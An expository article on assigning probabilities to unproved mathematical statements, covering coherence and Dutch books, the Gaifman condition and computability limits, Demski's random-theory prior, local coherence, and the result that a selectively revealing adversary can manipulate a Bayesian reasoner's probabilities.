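# Logical induction and the assignment of probabilities to unproved mathematical statements

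## Why does probability theory struggle with unproved mathematics?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who knows exactly how to compute π, but has never worked out its 87,653rd decimal digit, is uncertain whether that digit is a 7. More arithmetic would settle the matter, whereas no amount of thinking would reveal how an unseen coin toss landed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses that digit of π to illustrate the difference.

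Mathematicians routinely deal with logical uncertainty. They talk about the "evidence" for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the primes are distributed, and they choose problems partly by guessing which conjectures are true. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a simpler example. Someone who is asked whether an enormous number N is prime, and hasn't tried dividing it by anything, can reasonably answer "with probability about 1/ln N", because that is roughly the density of primes near N. For a number around 10^100, this is about 1 in 230. Yet whether N is prime is already fixed, and no random process determined it.

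Since at least 1950, people have tried to find rules, and preferably an algorithm, for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The most developed attempt is logical induction, a 2016 algorithm whose probabilities no fast betting strategy can exploit for unlimited gains. The standing practical objection to such schemes is that algorithms that enumerate proofs take exponential time, so they may never produce reasonable probabilities while anyone is around to use them. Judging that objection requires knowing what the schemes are for, and so why ordinary probability theory is inadequate, which takes a little logic to explain.

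### Theories, proofs and running times

A formal theory is a collection of axioms written in a language exact enough for a machine to recognise them. The example throughout is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. One axiom is x + 0 = x. Another is that x plus the successor of y equals the successor of x + y, where the successor of a number is the next one up.

A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, such as the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A sentence with a proof is called a theorem. For example, "1+1=2" has a short proof. Since 1 is the successor of 0, 1+1 is the successor of 1+0. And since 1+0 is 1, that successor is 2. Checking a proof is routine, but finding one can take centuries.

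A statement is undecided for a reasoner who has not yet found a proof or disproof of it. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is undecided for nearly everybody, though a laptop could compute the digit almost at once. A statement is independent of Peano arithmetic (PA) when no proof or disproof of it from PA's axioms exists. The standard example, from Kurt Gödel's 1931 work, is "PA is consistent", which is independent of PA if PA proves no falsehoods. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is undecided for everyone, and nobody knows whether it is also independent of PA.

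A problem is computable if some program solves it in finite time, however long that is. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n. In exponential time, the number of steps multiplies by some factor each time n increases by one. For example, schoolbook multiplication of two 50-digit numbers takes about 50² = 2,500 single-digit multiplications, while trying every setting of a 50-digit combination lock takes 10^50 attempts.

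### From coherence to omniscience

Write P(φ) for the probability of a sentence φ, a number from 0 to 1. Yuan states the rules of probability for sentences as three axioms:

1. A trivial truth has probability 1.
2. If φ and ψ are equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Probabilities that obey the rules are called coherent. For a reasoner who accepts PA, two sentences are equivalent if PA proves that they are either both true or both false.

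The rules look harmless. But suppose PA proves "if A then B". Then "B and A" is equivalent to plain A, and the third rule, applied to B, gives

P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term can't be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B), which means a statement can't be more probable than anything it implies. Now let A be "1+1=2", let B be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that the digit is a 7. Calculating the digit amounts to proving B. A statement that has a proof also has one under any extra assumption, so "if 1+1=2 then B" is a theorem too. The two halves don't have to be related, because in logic an "if… then" statement is false only when the first half is true and the second is false. So P(B) is at least P(1+1=2), which is 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to "not B", and P(B) is 0. In either case, P(B) can't be one tenth, which is the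 sensible answer.

Coherence requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Garriga Alonso (2018), in *Logical Induction*, a talk at Cambridge, concluded that a program that has to finish in finite time cannot correctly assign probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every disprovable one. Coherent reasoners can still be uncertain, but Yuan explains that their uncertainty is about which of the many structures satisfying PA's axioms is the real system of natural numbers. They may give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9, since the sentence holds in some of those structures and fails in others, but they may not give 0.9 to a claim about a digit of π, because the axioms settle it.

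In a comment under Yuan's post, the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield gave an example of ordinary reasoning that the rules forbid. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top sliced off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check, and Corfield gives a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and passing anyway. The probability of a pass was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and by Bayes' theorem confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A careful person would reason this way, but both starting probabilities are incoherent under the rules. The pass follows from simple algebra, so it should have had probability 1 before the friend spoke, and the formula should never have been at 50%.

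### The bookie who knows the digit

The usual defence of the coherence rules comes from Frank Ramsey, in a 1926 essay published after his death, and from Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Both treated probabilities as betting prices, so P(φ) = 0.6 means a willingness to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a share that pays $1 if φ is true. Suppose a person prices both "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow" at 60 cents. A bookie can sell him both shares for $1.20, but only one will pay out, so he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the argument is that a rational person's prices should not allow one.

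Suppose again that the digit is a 7, and that a person who hasn't calculated it prices the claim that it is a 7 at 10 cents. The bookie buys a share at that price and collects a dollar, so the seller loses 90 cents. De Finetti's standard counts this as a guaranteed loss, because the digit is a 7 in every logically possible situation. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with the objection that this standard is far too strict, because the bookie needs only one logical fact that his customer lacks.

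The rain bookie knows nothing that his customer doesn't, and the customer could have spotted the trap by adding up his own prices. The digit bookie, by contrast, has calculated the digit, and his customer hasn't. If the customer prices each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents, the full set of shares costs a dollar and pays a dollar. A bookie who hasn't done the calculation either then has no sure way to win, so it is hard to see what the customer did wrong, other than not knowing the digit.

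### Good, Savage and Hacking

The British mathematician I. J. Good discussed the problem in about a page of *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). He considers the claim that the millionth figure of π is a 7. The natural betting probability is about 1/10, he writes, but "unfortunately" his own theory, like most others, makes him reject that value. He thought the issue mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians constantly assume things they haven't proved, for instance that a sequence has nearly reached its limit because its last three terms are close together.

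Good's remedy is to change one axiom, which gives equivalent statements equal probabilities, so that it applies only "if you have seen that" they are equivalent. A theorem then gets probability 1 only once the reasoner has proved it. Good points out that on discovering a contradiction among someone's beliefs, one should say that the beliefs are *now* unreasonable, rather than that they were unreasonable all along, as one would have said under the original axiom. The change is significant because many Bayesians, as Corfield (2001) notes, consider it a basic tenet that logically equivalent sentences deserve equal confidence.

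Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory in which it can be rational not to do a calculation.

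In a reply published the same year, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1967) proposed that a logical relation should constrain a person's beliefs only once the person knows of it. Known theorems get probability 1, and if a person knows that one statement implies another, the probabilities must be consistent with that implication. This narrows the Dutch book argument, because losses show that a bettor is irrational only if he could have foreseen them from what he knew. Hacking's proposal develops Good's amended axiom into a general policy, under which the person who sold at 10 cents was not irrational.

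Requiring probabilities to respect only the logical relations a person knows about permits almost everyone's probabilities, including those with no basis. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 97% to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and a third of a percent to each of the other nine digits. He knows that exactly one of the ten claims is true, and his probabilities add up to 100%, so he has broken no relation he knows of. But he has no reason for choosing 97%. Garrabrant and colleagues object to Hacking's approach and its successors on these grounds, because relaxing the rules until a proof is found doesn't determine what the probability should be in the meantime.

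The gap is just as large for serious conjectures. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs are exactly 2 apart. Garrabrant and colleagues say the result tempted them to raise their confidence in the conjecture, and ask how much they should have raised it. The conjecture is known to imply Zhang's theorem, so by Bayes' theorem its new probability is its old probability divided by the old probability of Zhang's theorem. Someone who gave the conjecture 0.6 and the theorem 0.8 moves to 0.75, while someone who gave them 0.6 and 0.99 moves to about 0.61. Hacking's proposal permits both pairs, along with any other in which the conjecture is no likelier than the theorem, so the size of the update depends entirely on starting probabilities that nothing has fixed.

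### Is there a problem at all?

The physicist Matt Leifer argues that logical omniscience "was never a real problem in the first place". He made his case in a comment on *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson, 2016), a post in which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recommended the logical induction paper. Leifer reads the Dutch book argument as ruling out only bets that the agent *believes* are certain to lose. On this reading, the argument doesn't require omniscience, and mathematicians can reasonably bet on the Riemann hypothesis. He accepts that probabilities then add up only where the agent believes the alternatives exclude each other. He thinks this is right even outside mathematics. For example, a person may take "the next car is red" and "the next car is green" to be exclusive until they see a red car with green racing stripes.

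Another commenter, Corey, answered with Cox's theorem, which derives the probability rules without betting, from a few conditions on how a numerical measure of plausibility should extend ordinary logic. Those conditions lead immediately to omniscience, so the problem isn't peculiar to the betting argument. This doesn't refute Leifer, who could restrict Cox's conditions to the logic the agent believes in, just as he restricted the bets.

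The better reply is that Leifer answers the charge of irrationality but doesn't help anyone decide what odds to put on a conjecture. He is right, I think most people would agree, that selling at 10 cents is not irrational. But his standard doesn't rule out the man with the 97 cents either. Leifer would not be embarrassed by this, because he thinks there is no situation in which all rational agents must accept inductive reasoning, about digits or anything else. His position may be enough for someone who wants a definition of irrationality, but not for someone who wants a usable probability. The schemes in the following sections all try to provide one.

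Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen requirements from the literature for a good method of producing it, and show that no method can meet all of them together. Five matter most here:

- Some program should be able to compute the probabilities, and to go on refining them as it works.
- The probabilities should respect the logic that the reasoner already knows. If a program can give only one output, then "it outputs 0 on input 7" and "it outputs 1 on input 7" should have probabilities adding up to at most 1, and this should hold before anyone has run the program.
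- Where nothing better is available, probabilities should match frequencies. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, each claim that such a digit is a 7 should get about 1/10.
- Nothing should sit at probability 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof. Bayes' theorem multiplies the old probability by a factor, and no factor ever moves a zero.
- The method should run in usable time. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their own algorithm fails here, and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

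## Can an algorithm compute consistent probabilities for arithmetic?

It is hard to satisfy two of the requirements for a good method together: that a program can compute the probabilities and that the probabilities respect logic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted both from the 1950s onwards. He hoped to put probabilities on a language rich enough for all of empirical science, which has to include arithmetic, and thought of the resulting system as the design for a machine that learns. In the preprint *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) work out how close to computable the probabilities for such a language can get. The answer depends on how much logic the probabilities have to respect, but no program can compute probabilities that meet even the weakest version of coherence in the preprint.

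### Weighing the completions of PA

The standard picture of coherent probabilities goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964). PA leaves some sentences undecided. A completion of PA settles all of them. It is a consistent set of sentences that contains every theorem of PA and, for each sentence, either the sentence or its negation.

PA has infinitely many completions. Suppose a total weight of 1 is spread over them, and let P(φ) be the weight of those that contain φ. Theorems get probability 1, because every completion contains them. If PA proves that two sentences exclude each other, no completion contains both, so the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. P is therefore coherent. Conversely, every coherent P comes from exactly one such weighting. For example, giving "PA is consistent" a probability of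 0.9 means putting nine tenths of the weight on completions that contain it.

Even if PA is consistent, some of its completions contain the sentence "PA is inconsistent". Logicians number all the possible proofs, which turns "PA is consistent" into a claim about numbers: for every n, proof number n does not end in 0=1. PA can check any particular n, so if PA is consistent, it proves each instance of the claim, but it doesn't prove the general claim. Some completions therefore contain all of those instances and also the sentence "for some n, proof number n ends in 0=1". No contradiction follows, because any proof of one would be finite and could use only finitely many of the instances. A structure that satisfies such a completion has extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the claim fails for one of them.

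### The Gaifman condition

Gaifman's paper also contains a rule that excludes these completions. The Gaifman condition requires that

P(for every n, F(n)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)).

The Gaifman condition says that "every number" means 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else. Mercier and colleagues think this is a natural requirement. For someone who will only ever meet a sequence of swans, "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. They also show that the condition holds automatically if only structures whose objects all have names in the language are allowed.

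The Gaifman condition also allows confidence in a universal claim to approach 1 as more of its instances are confirmed. Let U be the claim "for every n, F(n)", and suppose that F has held in the first n cases. U implies all of those cases, so by Bayes' theorem its new probability is P(U) divided by the old probability that the first n cases hold. If P(U) is 0.2 and the probability of the first n cases falls towards 0.5 as n grows, confidence in U rises towards 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 but never exceeds it. The completions in which every instance is true but U is false have a total probability of 0.3. Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls towards 0.2 instead, so confidence in U tends to 1.

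Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that a coherent probability can confirm every general claim that has a suitable model if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence with such a model.

### When probability collapses into truth

The trouble is that in pure arithmetic there is nothing left to learn. Mercier and colleagues prove that if P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P gives probability 1 to every arithmetical sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every one that is false. (A misprint in their second condition on P gives a product of two probabilities where the proof needs a sum.) The argument starts with the simplest sentences and works upwards:

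1. A finite calculation settles a sentence like "91 is prime". PA can carry out the calculation, so it proves the sentence or disproves it, and coherence gives the right value.
2. Next take "there is an n such that F(n)", where a calculation can check F for each n. If this is true, some number k satisfies F, PA proves F(k), and the sentence gets probability 1. If it is false, PA disproves F(0), F(1) and so on, so the probability that one of the first n numbers satisfies F is 0 for every n. The Gaifman condition says that the whole sentence gets the limit of these zeros, which is 0.
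3. "For every n, F(n)" is the negation of "there is an n such that not F(n)". Since P(not φ) = 1 − P(φ), it gets the right value too. Goldbach's conjecture has this form, which logicians call Π1.
4. Now put another quantifier ("for every" or "there is") in front and repeat the argument. The twin prime conjecture has two: for every n, there is a prime p above n such that p+2 is also prime. Sentences of this form are called Π2. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with a finite string of quantifiers at the front, so the argument eventually reaches all of them.

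Coherence alone is enough for the first step and half of the second. It is not enough for false sentences of the form "there is an n such that...", because PA can't disprove some of them, such as "PA is inconsistent".

So under the Gaifman condition, Goldbach's conjecture can't have a probability of 0.9. Its probability must be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and assigning the right value requires knowing which. The condition also rules out non-dogmatism, the requirement that no sentence has probability 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof, because it gives every independent sentence a probability of 0 or 1.

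A theorem of Alfred Tarski's implies that no program can compute P or even produce a series of guesses that converges to it. Tarski gave each sentence a code number and proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. If one did, we could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. If a formula defined P, then "P gives probability 1 to the sentence with code number x" would pick out the true sentences, so no formula defines P. Arithmetic can describe the behaviour of any program, including what its outputs converge to, so if a program's outputs gave P or converged to it, some formula would define P.

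Gaifman knew this, and in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), he and Marc Snir deliberately gave every mathematical truth probability 1 and added symbols for empirical matters, so that all the uncertainty was about those. They counted P as definable if a formula defined its values on simple combinations of particular empirical facts, since these values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then contains almost no arithmetic, even though the purpose of using a rich language was to include it. The approach doesn't help with unproved conjectures, because it already gives every mathematical statement probability 1 or 0.

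### Giving up the Gaifman condition

The obvious response is to drop the Gaifman condition and keep only coherence, which depends on what PA proves rather than on what is true. Tarski's theorem then no longer applies, and Mercier and colleagues construct a coherent probability assignment from a single completion of PA.

We can build a completion of PA by starting with its theorems and going through all the sentences of the language in some order. If the collection so far doesn't disprove a sentence, we add it, and otherwise we add its negation. We then define P to be 1 for every sentence in the completion and 0 for the rest.

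A program can't carry this out directly, because it can't confirm that no disproof exists. But it can assume that a sentence has no disproof until its search finds one, and then correct the entries that depended on that assumption. For the first ten sentences, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways of choosing between each sentence and its negation. The program can try these in a fixed order and discard each one when it turns out to be contradictory, so it revises its guess about the tenth sentence at most 1,023 times. No algorithm can always tell whether the last revision has happened. Probabilities of this kind are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive guesses converge to them, but with no computable sign of how close the current guess is.

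This P is a poor set of beliefs for two reasons. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first in the list, it gets probability 1, because PA can't disprove it (assuming PA is consistent). And since every probability is 0 or 1, no evidence can change any of them. Mercier and colleagues fix the second problem by building several completions from different starting assumptions and averaging them with fixed weights, which produces probabilities that evidence can change. The average can also cover infinitely many completions, for example by putting each sentence of the language first in the list in turn and giving the resulting completions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. This average is still limit-computable, and it gives every independent sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. According to the post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Abram Demski had already proposed a different coherent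 assignment in 2012, based on random theories, that a program can approximate.

### Why nothing simpler will do

Mercier and colleagues show that coherence over PA rules out a program that computes the probabilities to any desired accuracy. It also rules out a program that produces ever better upper bounds, or one that produces ever better lower bounds, which would at least let one say "the probability is 0.3 or more".

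Suppose that a program produces lower bounds for some coherent P, and that they converge to the right values. Go through the list of all sentences again, and for each one choose either the sentence or its negation, so that everything chosen so far has a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two options must work, because their probabilities add up to the positive number from the step before. The program can find one that works by waiting until a lower bound rises above zero. The choices never contradict PA, since anything PA disproves has probability 0. Carried on forever, this procedure computes a completion of PA. (Upper bounds would do equally well, because an upper bound on P(not φ) gives a lower bound on P(φ).)

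No program can compute a consistent completion of PA. The proof uses ideas from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program C decides which sentences belong to some consistent completion. We can then write a second program, D, that runs C on the sentence "D outputs 0" and outputs 1 if C's answer is yes and 0 if it is no. In the first case, PA can prove that D outputs 1 by following the calculation, so the completion contains that sentence along with "D outputs 0" and is inconsistent. In the second case, PA proves "D outputs 0", so the completion must contain that sentence and C's answer was wrong.

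Coherent probabilities over PA are therefore limit-computable at best. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite reasoners, because no one ever knows whether the current guess is close to the limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. They contrast this with large-sample statistics, where limit theorems come with rates of convergence and sensible scientists trust a theorem on finite data only when the rate is reasonable. No algorithm can supply such a rate here, because a program that could compute how long to wait for any given accuracy on any given sentence could wait that long and so compute P, which is not computable.

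This is a fair criticism of convergence as a guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object to relying on coherence in the limit, since a reasoner could be 100% sure both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until it runs the program. However, an algorithm with a coherent limit can still make useful guesses along the way. Two algorithms can have the same limit even if one gives sensible odds on the first day and the other gives nonsense for a million years. The theorem concerns the limit, and one can put further conditions on the guesses made before it. Logical inductors, which are also coherent only in the limit, are an attempt to do that.

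### A prior that learns, and why no program can approach it

Hutter and colleagues instead kept the Gaifman condition. They were interested in general reasoning under uncertainty, and wanted starting probabilities that would let a reasoner learn general laws from examples.

A prior that treats every raven alike can easily fail to learn from observations. Suppose someone treats the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss, so that the first n ravens are all black with probability 1/2^n. After a million black ravens, the chance that the next one is black is still 1/2. The probability that all ravens are black remains zero, and the probability that a non-black raven exists remains 1.

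Their construction puts the probability on whole structures instead. They list every sentence that is true in some structure where every false general claim has a counterexample that can be named. For the ith sentence in the list, they choose one such structure that makes it true and give it a weight of 1/(i × (i+1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen structures in which it is true. Every sentence in the list therefore starts with a positive probability, and the Gaifman condition holds in the mixture because it holds in each structure. Confidence that all ravens are black tends to 1 as black ravens accumulate.

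Computing these weights, though, requires deciding which sentences have a structure of the right kind, and no program can do that. Hutter and colleagues call their example of a reasoning agent fictitious for this reason, and leave the approximations as an open problem.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that the problem has no solution. They proved this around the time of a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute behind the logical induction paper, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the result's publication. They started from a weaker requirement than the full Gaifman condition. It seems reasonable that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a true Π1 sentence, with no exceptions, should become certain of it in the limit. They proved that this requirement, together with some plausible coherence properties, forces a computable reasoner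 to give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

A sentence about the program's own probabilities shows why. Let S be the sentence "on infinitely many days, the program gives S a probability below 1%". Gödel's methods allow a sentence to refer to itself like this, and S is Π2 because it says that for every day there is a later day when the probability is below 1%. Suppose S is false. Then from some day N onwards, the program always gives S a probability of at least 1%. This is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1. But it implies that S is false, so the probability of S must tend to 0, which contradicts its staying at 1% or above. So S is true, but the limit of its probability is at most 1%. The same argument works for any other threshold.

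Given the axioms of arithmetic, the distribution of Hutter and colleagues assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic, including S, so no program's guesses can converge to that distribution. Tarski's theorem also implies this, but Sawin and Demski's result rules out a natural weaker approach as well, that of requiring certainty only about true Π1 sentences and hoping that the probabilities of other sentences will be acceptable.

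For probabilities that are coherent over PA, the impossible combinations are these:

- No program can compute them to any desired accuracy.
- If they satisfy the Gaifman condition, no formula of arithmetic defines them, so they aren't even limit-computable.
- If they satisfy the Gaifman condition, they can't also keep independent sentences strictly between 0 and 1.
- If they are limit-computable, they can't give probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence while keeping all true Π2 sentences above some fixed positive level.

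Coherence, limit-computability and open-mindedness about independent sentences do go together, as the infinite mixture of completions shows.

### Incomputable and merely slow

These theorems hold no matter how fast the computer is. A separate, practical objection to schemes that enumerate proofs is that some computations would finish eventually but take exponential time.

A program can decide whether PA proves φ in under a million symbols by writing out every string of under a million symbols and checking whether any of them is a proof of φ. The search is finite, though no physical computer could complete it. No program can decide, for every φ, whether PA proves φ at all. This is solely because there is no limit on how long a proof might be, so when a search has failed so far, there is in general no way to tell whether a longer proof exists.

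Many claims that people are uncertain about don't involve this difficulty. A program can compute the coherent probability of any claim about a particular digit of π by working out the digit, and the only obstacle is the time it takes. There may be no finite computation that settles Goldbach's conjecture, but even there, a scheme that produces one number per sentence per day can compute each day's numbers in finite time. The impossibility theorems, such as Sawin and Demski's, restrict what these numbers can converge to, but they don't prevent a program from computing them.

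## How did the early schemes turn proof search into probabilities?

When we build a completion of PA one sentence at a time, the order of the sentences determines which independent sentences are included. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) makes the order random and defines a sentence's probability as its chance of being included.

### Building a theory at random

Demski's process starts with an empty collection of sentences, or with the axioms of PA for a reasoner who accepts them. It then repeats two steps forever:

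1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise throw it away.

Demski builds each sentence from pieces ("not", "and", "for every" and so on), choosing each piece with a fixed probability. Every extra piece makes a sentence rarer, so the draws favour short sentences. Jeremy Hahn, in notes from a MIRI workshop, restates the process with a simpler rule that gives a sentence of length n a weight proportional to 1/2^n. A sentence ten symbols longer than another is then about a thousand times rarer. But every sentence has some chance on each draw, so each one comes up eventually.

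The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent collection that includes the axioms, so the process keeps it the first time it comes up, and its probability is 1. The process never keeps a disprovable sentence, so that sentence has probability 0. If A implies B, then once the process has kept A it can't keep "not B", so it eventually keeps B, which makes B at least as probable as A. For an independent sentence, either the sentence or its negation could be the first draw, so its probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

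Since no program can confirm that a collection is consistent, Demski replaces the consistency test with a search for contradictions that runs for a limited time t. To estimate the probability of A, the program builds a great many random theories, one after another. After each draw, it enumerates proofs for t steps, looking for a contradiction among the sentences it has kept. If it finds one, it withdraws the sentence it has just added. It stops when either A or "not A" is in the theory, records which, adds 1 to t and starts again from scratch. The estimate is the share of theories that ended up with A. (Read literally, Demski's pseudocode stops at the first A or "not A" it draws, even if it has just withdrawn that sentence, but his text makes the intention clear.)

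Every contradiction has a finite proof, so a long enough search will find it. The program may miss contradictions in some early theories, and the results from those theories stay in the count, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of it. The estimate therefore converges to the right probability, though there is no way to compute how close it is.

### An example with two sentences

Suppose each draw picks one of four sentences with equal probability: A, "not A", B or "not B". Suppose also that "A implies B" is a theorem, but the search takes 1,000 steps to find the conflict between A and "not B".

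Before the program finds the proof, it can detect a conflict only between a sentence and its negation. It accepts whichever of A and "not A" comes up first, and both are equally likely to be first, so A has probability 1/2. The same goes for B.

Once the search is long enough to find the proof, the program no longer allows A and "not B" together. There are four possible first draws, each with probability 1/4:

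- If A comes first, the program will reject "not B", so B gets in as well. This puts 1/4 on "A and B".
- If B comes first, A is still open, and the next draw of A or "not A" settles it. This puts 1/8 on "A and B" and 1/8 on "not A, but B".
- If "not A" comes first, B is still open. This puts 1/8 on "not A, but B" and 1/8 on "neither".
- If "not B" comes first, the program will reject A, so "not A" gets in. This puts 1/4 on "neither".

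So the probability of A is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the probability of B is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 5/8. Both changes are in the right direction. A should become less likely because anything that refutes B also refutes A, and B should become more likely because anything that proves A also proves B.

The program's running estimate for A approaches 3/8 slowly because it includes about 1,000 theories counted while A still had an even chance. The estimate will be around 0.44 after 2,000 theories and around 0.376 after 100,000.

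### Consistency over a finite stock

A reasoner with limited time will inevitably miss some contradictions among its beliefs, so we need a standard for its probabilities before it finds them. Gaifman (2004) suggested one in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. As Demski summarises it, Gaifman's system assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences, and requires them to be consistent only with deductions whose every step is in that set. This kind of requirement is called local coherence.

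Gaifman's example is Marin Mersenne, who believed in the 17th century that 2^67 − 1 is prime. It actually equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, a factorisation that nobody found until 1903. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, Mersenne's claim implies that 0 = 1. By the standard of full coherence, his beliefs were therefore as bad as believing that 0 = 1, but they were locally coherent as long as his stock of sentences didn't include the lines of that multiplication.

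Local coherence can miss simple mistakes. Suppose someone has proved that no two of A, B and C can be true together, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Each pair passes the check, because the probabilities of two exclusive claims may add up to 1. But at most one of the three claims is true, so a person who buys a share in each, paying $1 if the claim is true, spends $1.50 and gets back at most $1. Adding "A or B" to the set of sentences being checked, along with the fact that it excludes C, exposes the mistake. The addition rule gives "A or B" a probability of 1, so C would have to have probability 0. The standard becomes stricter as the set grows, and in the limit of all sentences and all proofs it becomes full coherence.

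Local coherence also leaves most of the probabilities undetermined. With A and B in the stock and "A implies B" proved, it requires only that A is no more probable than B. Demski's 3/8 and 5/8 meet this requirement, but so do 0.1 and 0.97. Like Hacking's policy, local coherence can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but it doesn't determine which of the consistent sets to adopt.

Paul Christiano, then a student at Berkeley, tried to supply an algorithm as well as a standard in *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, a report that MIRI released in June 2014. He proposed a tractable method of assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. The main difficulty, in his view, was to relax logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited time, without losing the ability to draw useful inferences or respond correctly to evidence. He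 also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what we observe in the physical world, so that ordinary observations can count as evidence about abstract mathematics. In January 2015, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein still wrote, in an overview released by MIRI, that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty existed.

### Treating each proof as evidence

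One open problem was how to respond to a new proof. In the example above, a Bayesian might start by treating A and B as two independent coin tosses, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 1/4. If the Bayesian then learns that A implies B, they rule out "A and not B" and scale up the other three combinations to 1/3 each. A then has a probability of 1/3 and B has 2/3, while Demski's process gives 3/8 and 5/8.

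The difference is small here, but it means that the program doesn't treat proofs as it treats other evidence. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 3* makes the same point about a later version of Demski's scheme, in which adding a sentence as an axiom has a different effect from updating on it. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* describes a related puzzle of Christiano's. When a program computes a new instance of a general claim, its confidence in the claim should presumably rise as much as it would if another machine computed the instance and the program updated on the output. Designing a scheme with this property is hard.

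Demski had another reason for wanting Bayesian updates. A reasoner can plan how to respond to a proof before one is found, and the best plan according to its current beliefs is normally to update by Bayes' theorem. A reasoner that will respond differently has a reason to modify itself in advance. So it is natural to try a single computable prior over mathematical sentences and update it this way on each new theorem.

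Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal, and in what order, can push this reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like without saying anything false. The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, goes as follows.

Let P be a computable prior. It must follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and give every theorem a probability above zero, but it need not reflect any other knowledge. Let x be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. To lower the probability of x, the adversary needs a theorem t for which P(t given x) is at most 1/2.

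Some theorem must have a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above 1/2. Then every disprovable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could therefore take any sentence, calculate its probability given x, and answer "yes" if the result was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every disprovable sentence. But no program can do this, for the same reason that no program can compute a completion of PA.

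Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t", and the adversary reveals a proof of it. The update removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x. It removes none of the cases where x is false, because "x implies t" holds automatically there. So the odds on x fall by half or more. The updated prior still meets all the conditions, so there is another suitable theorem and the adversary can repeat the process. If x starts at probability 1/2 and its odds halve each time, its probability falls to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and, after ten proofs, 1/1025.

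To push x back up, the adversary finds a disprovable sentence c whose probability given "not x" is at least 1/2, and reveals a proof of "c implies x". This removes at least half the probability of "not x". If x is independent, the adversary can alternate between the two tricks forever, so the probability of x never converges.

The adversary gains by revealing the implication while withholding t. If t is independent of x under the prior, then learning t as well would return x to its original probability. In the two-coin example, learning "A implies B" lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3, and then learning B raises it back to 1/2. But the adversary always has more theorems to withhold.

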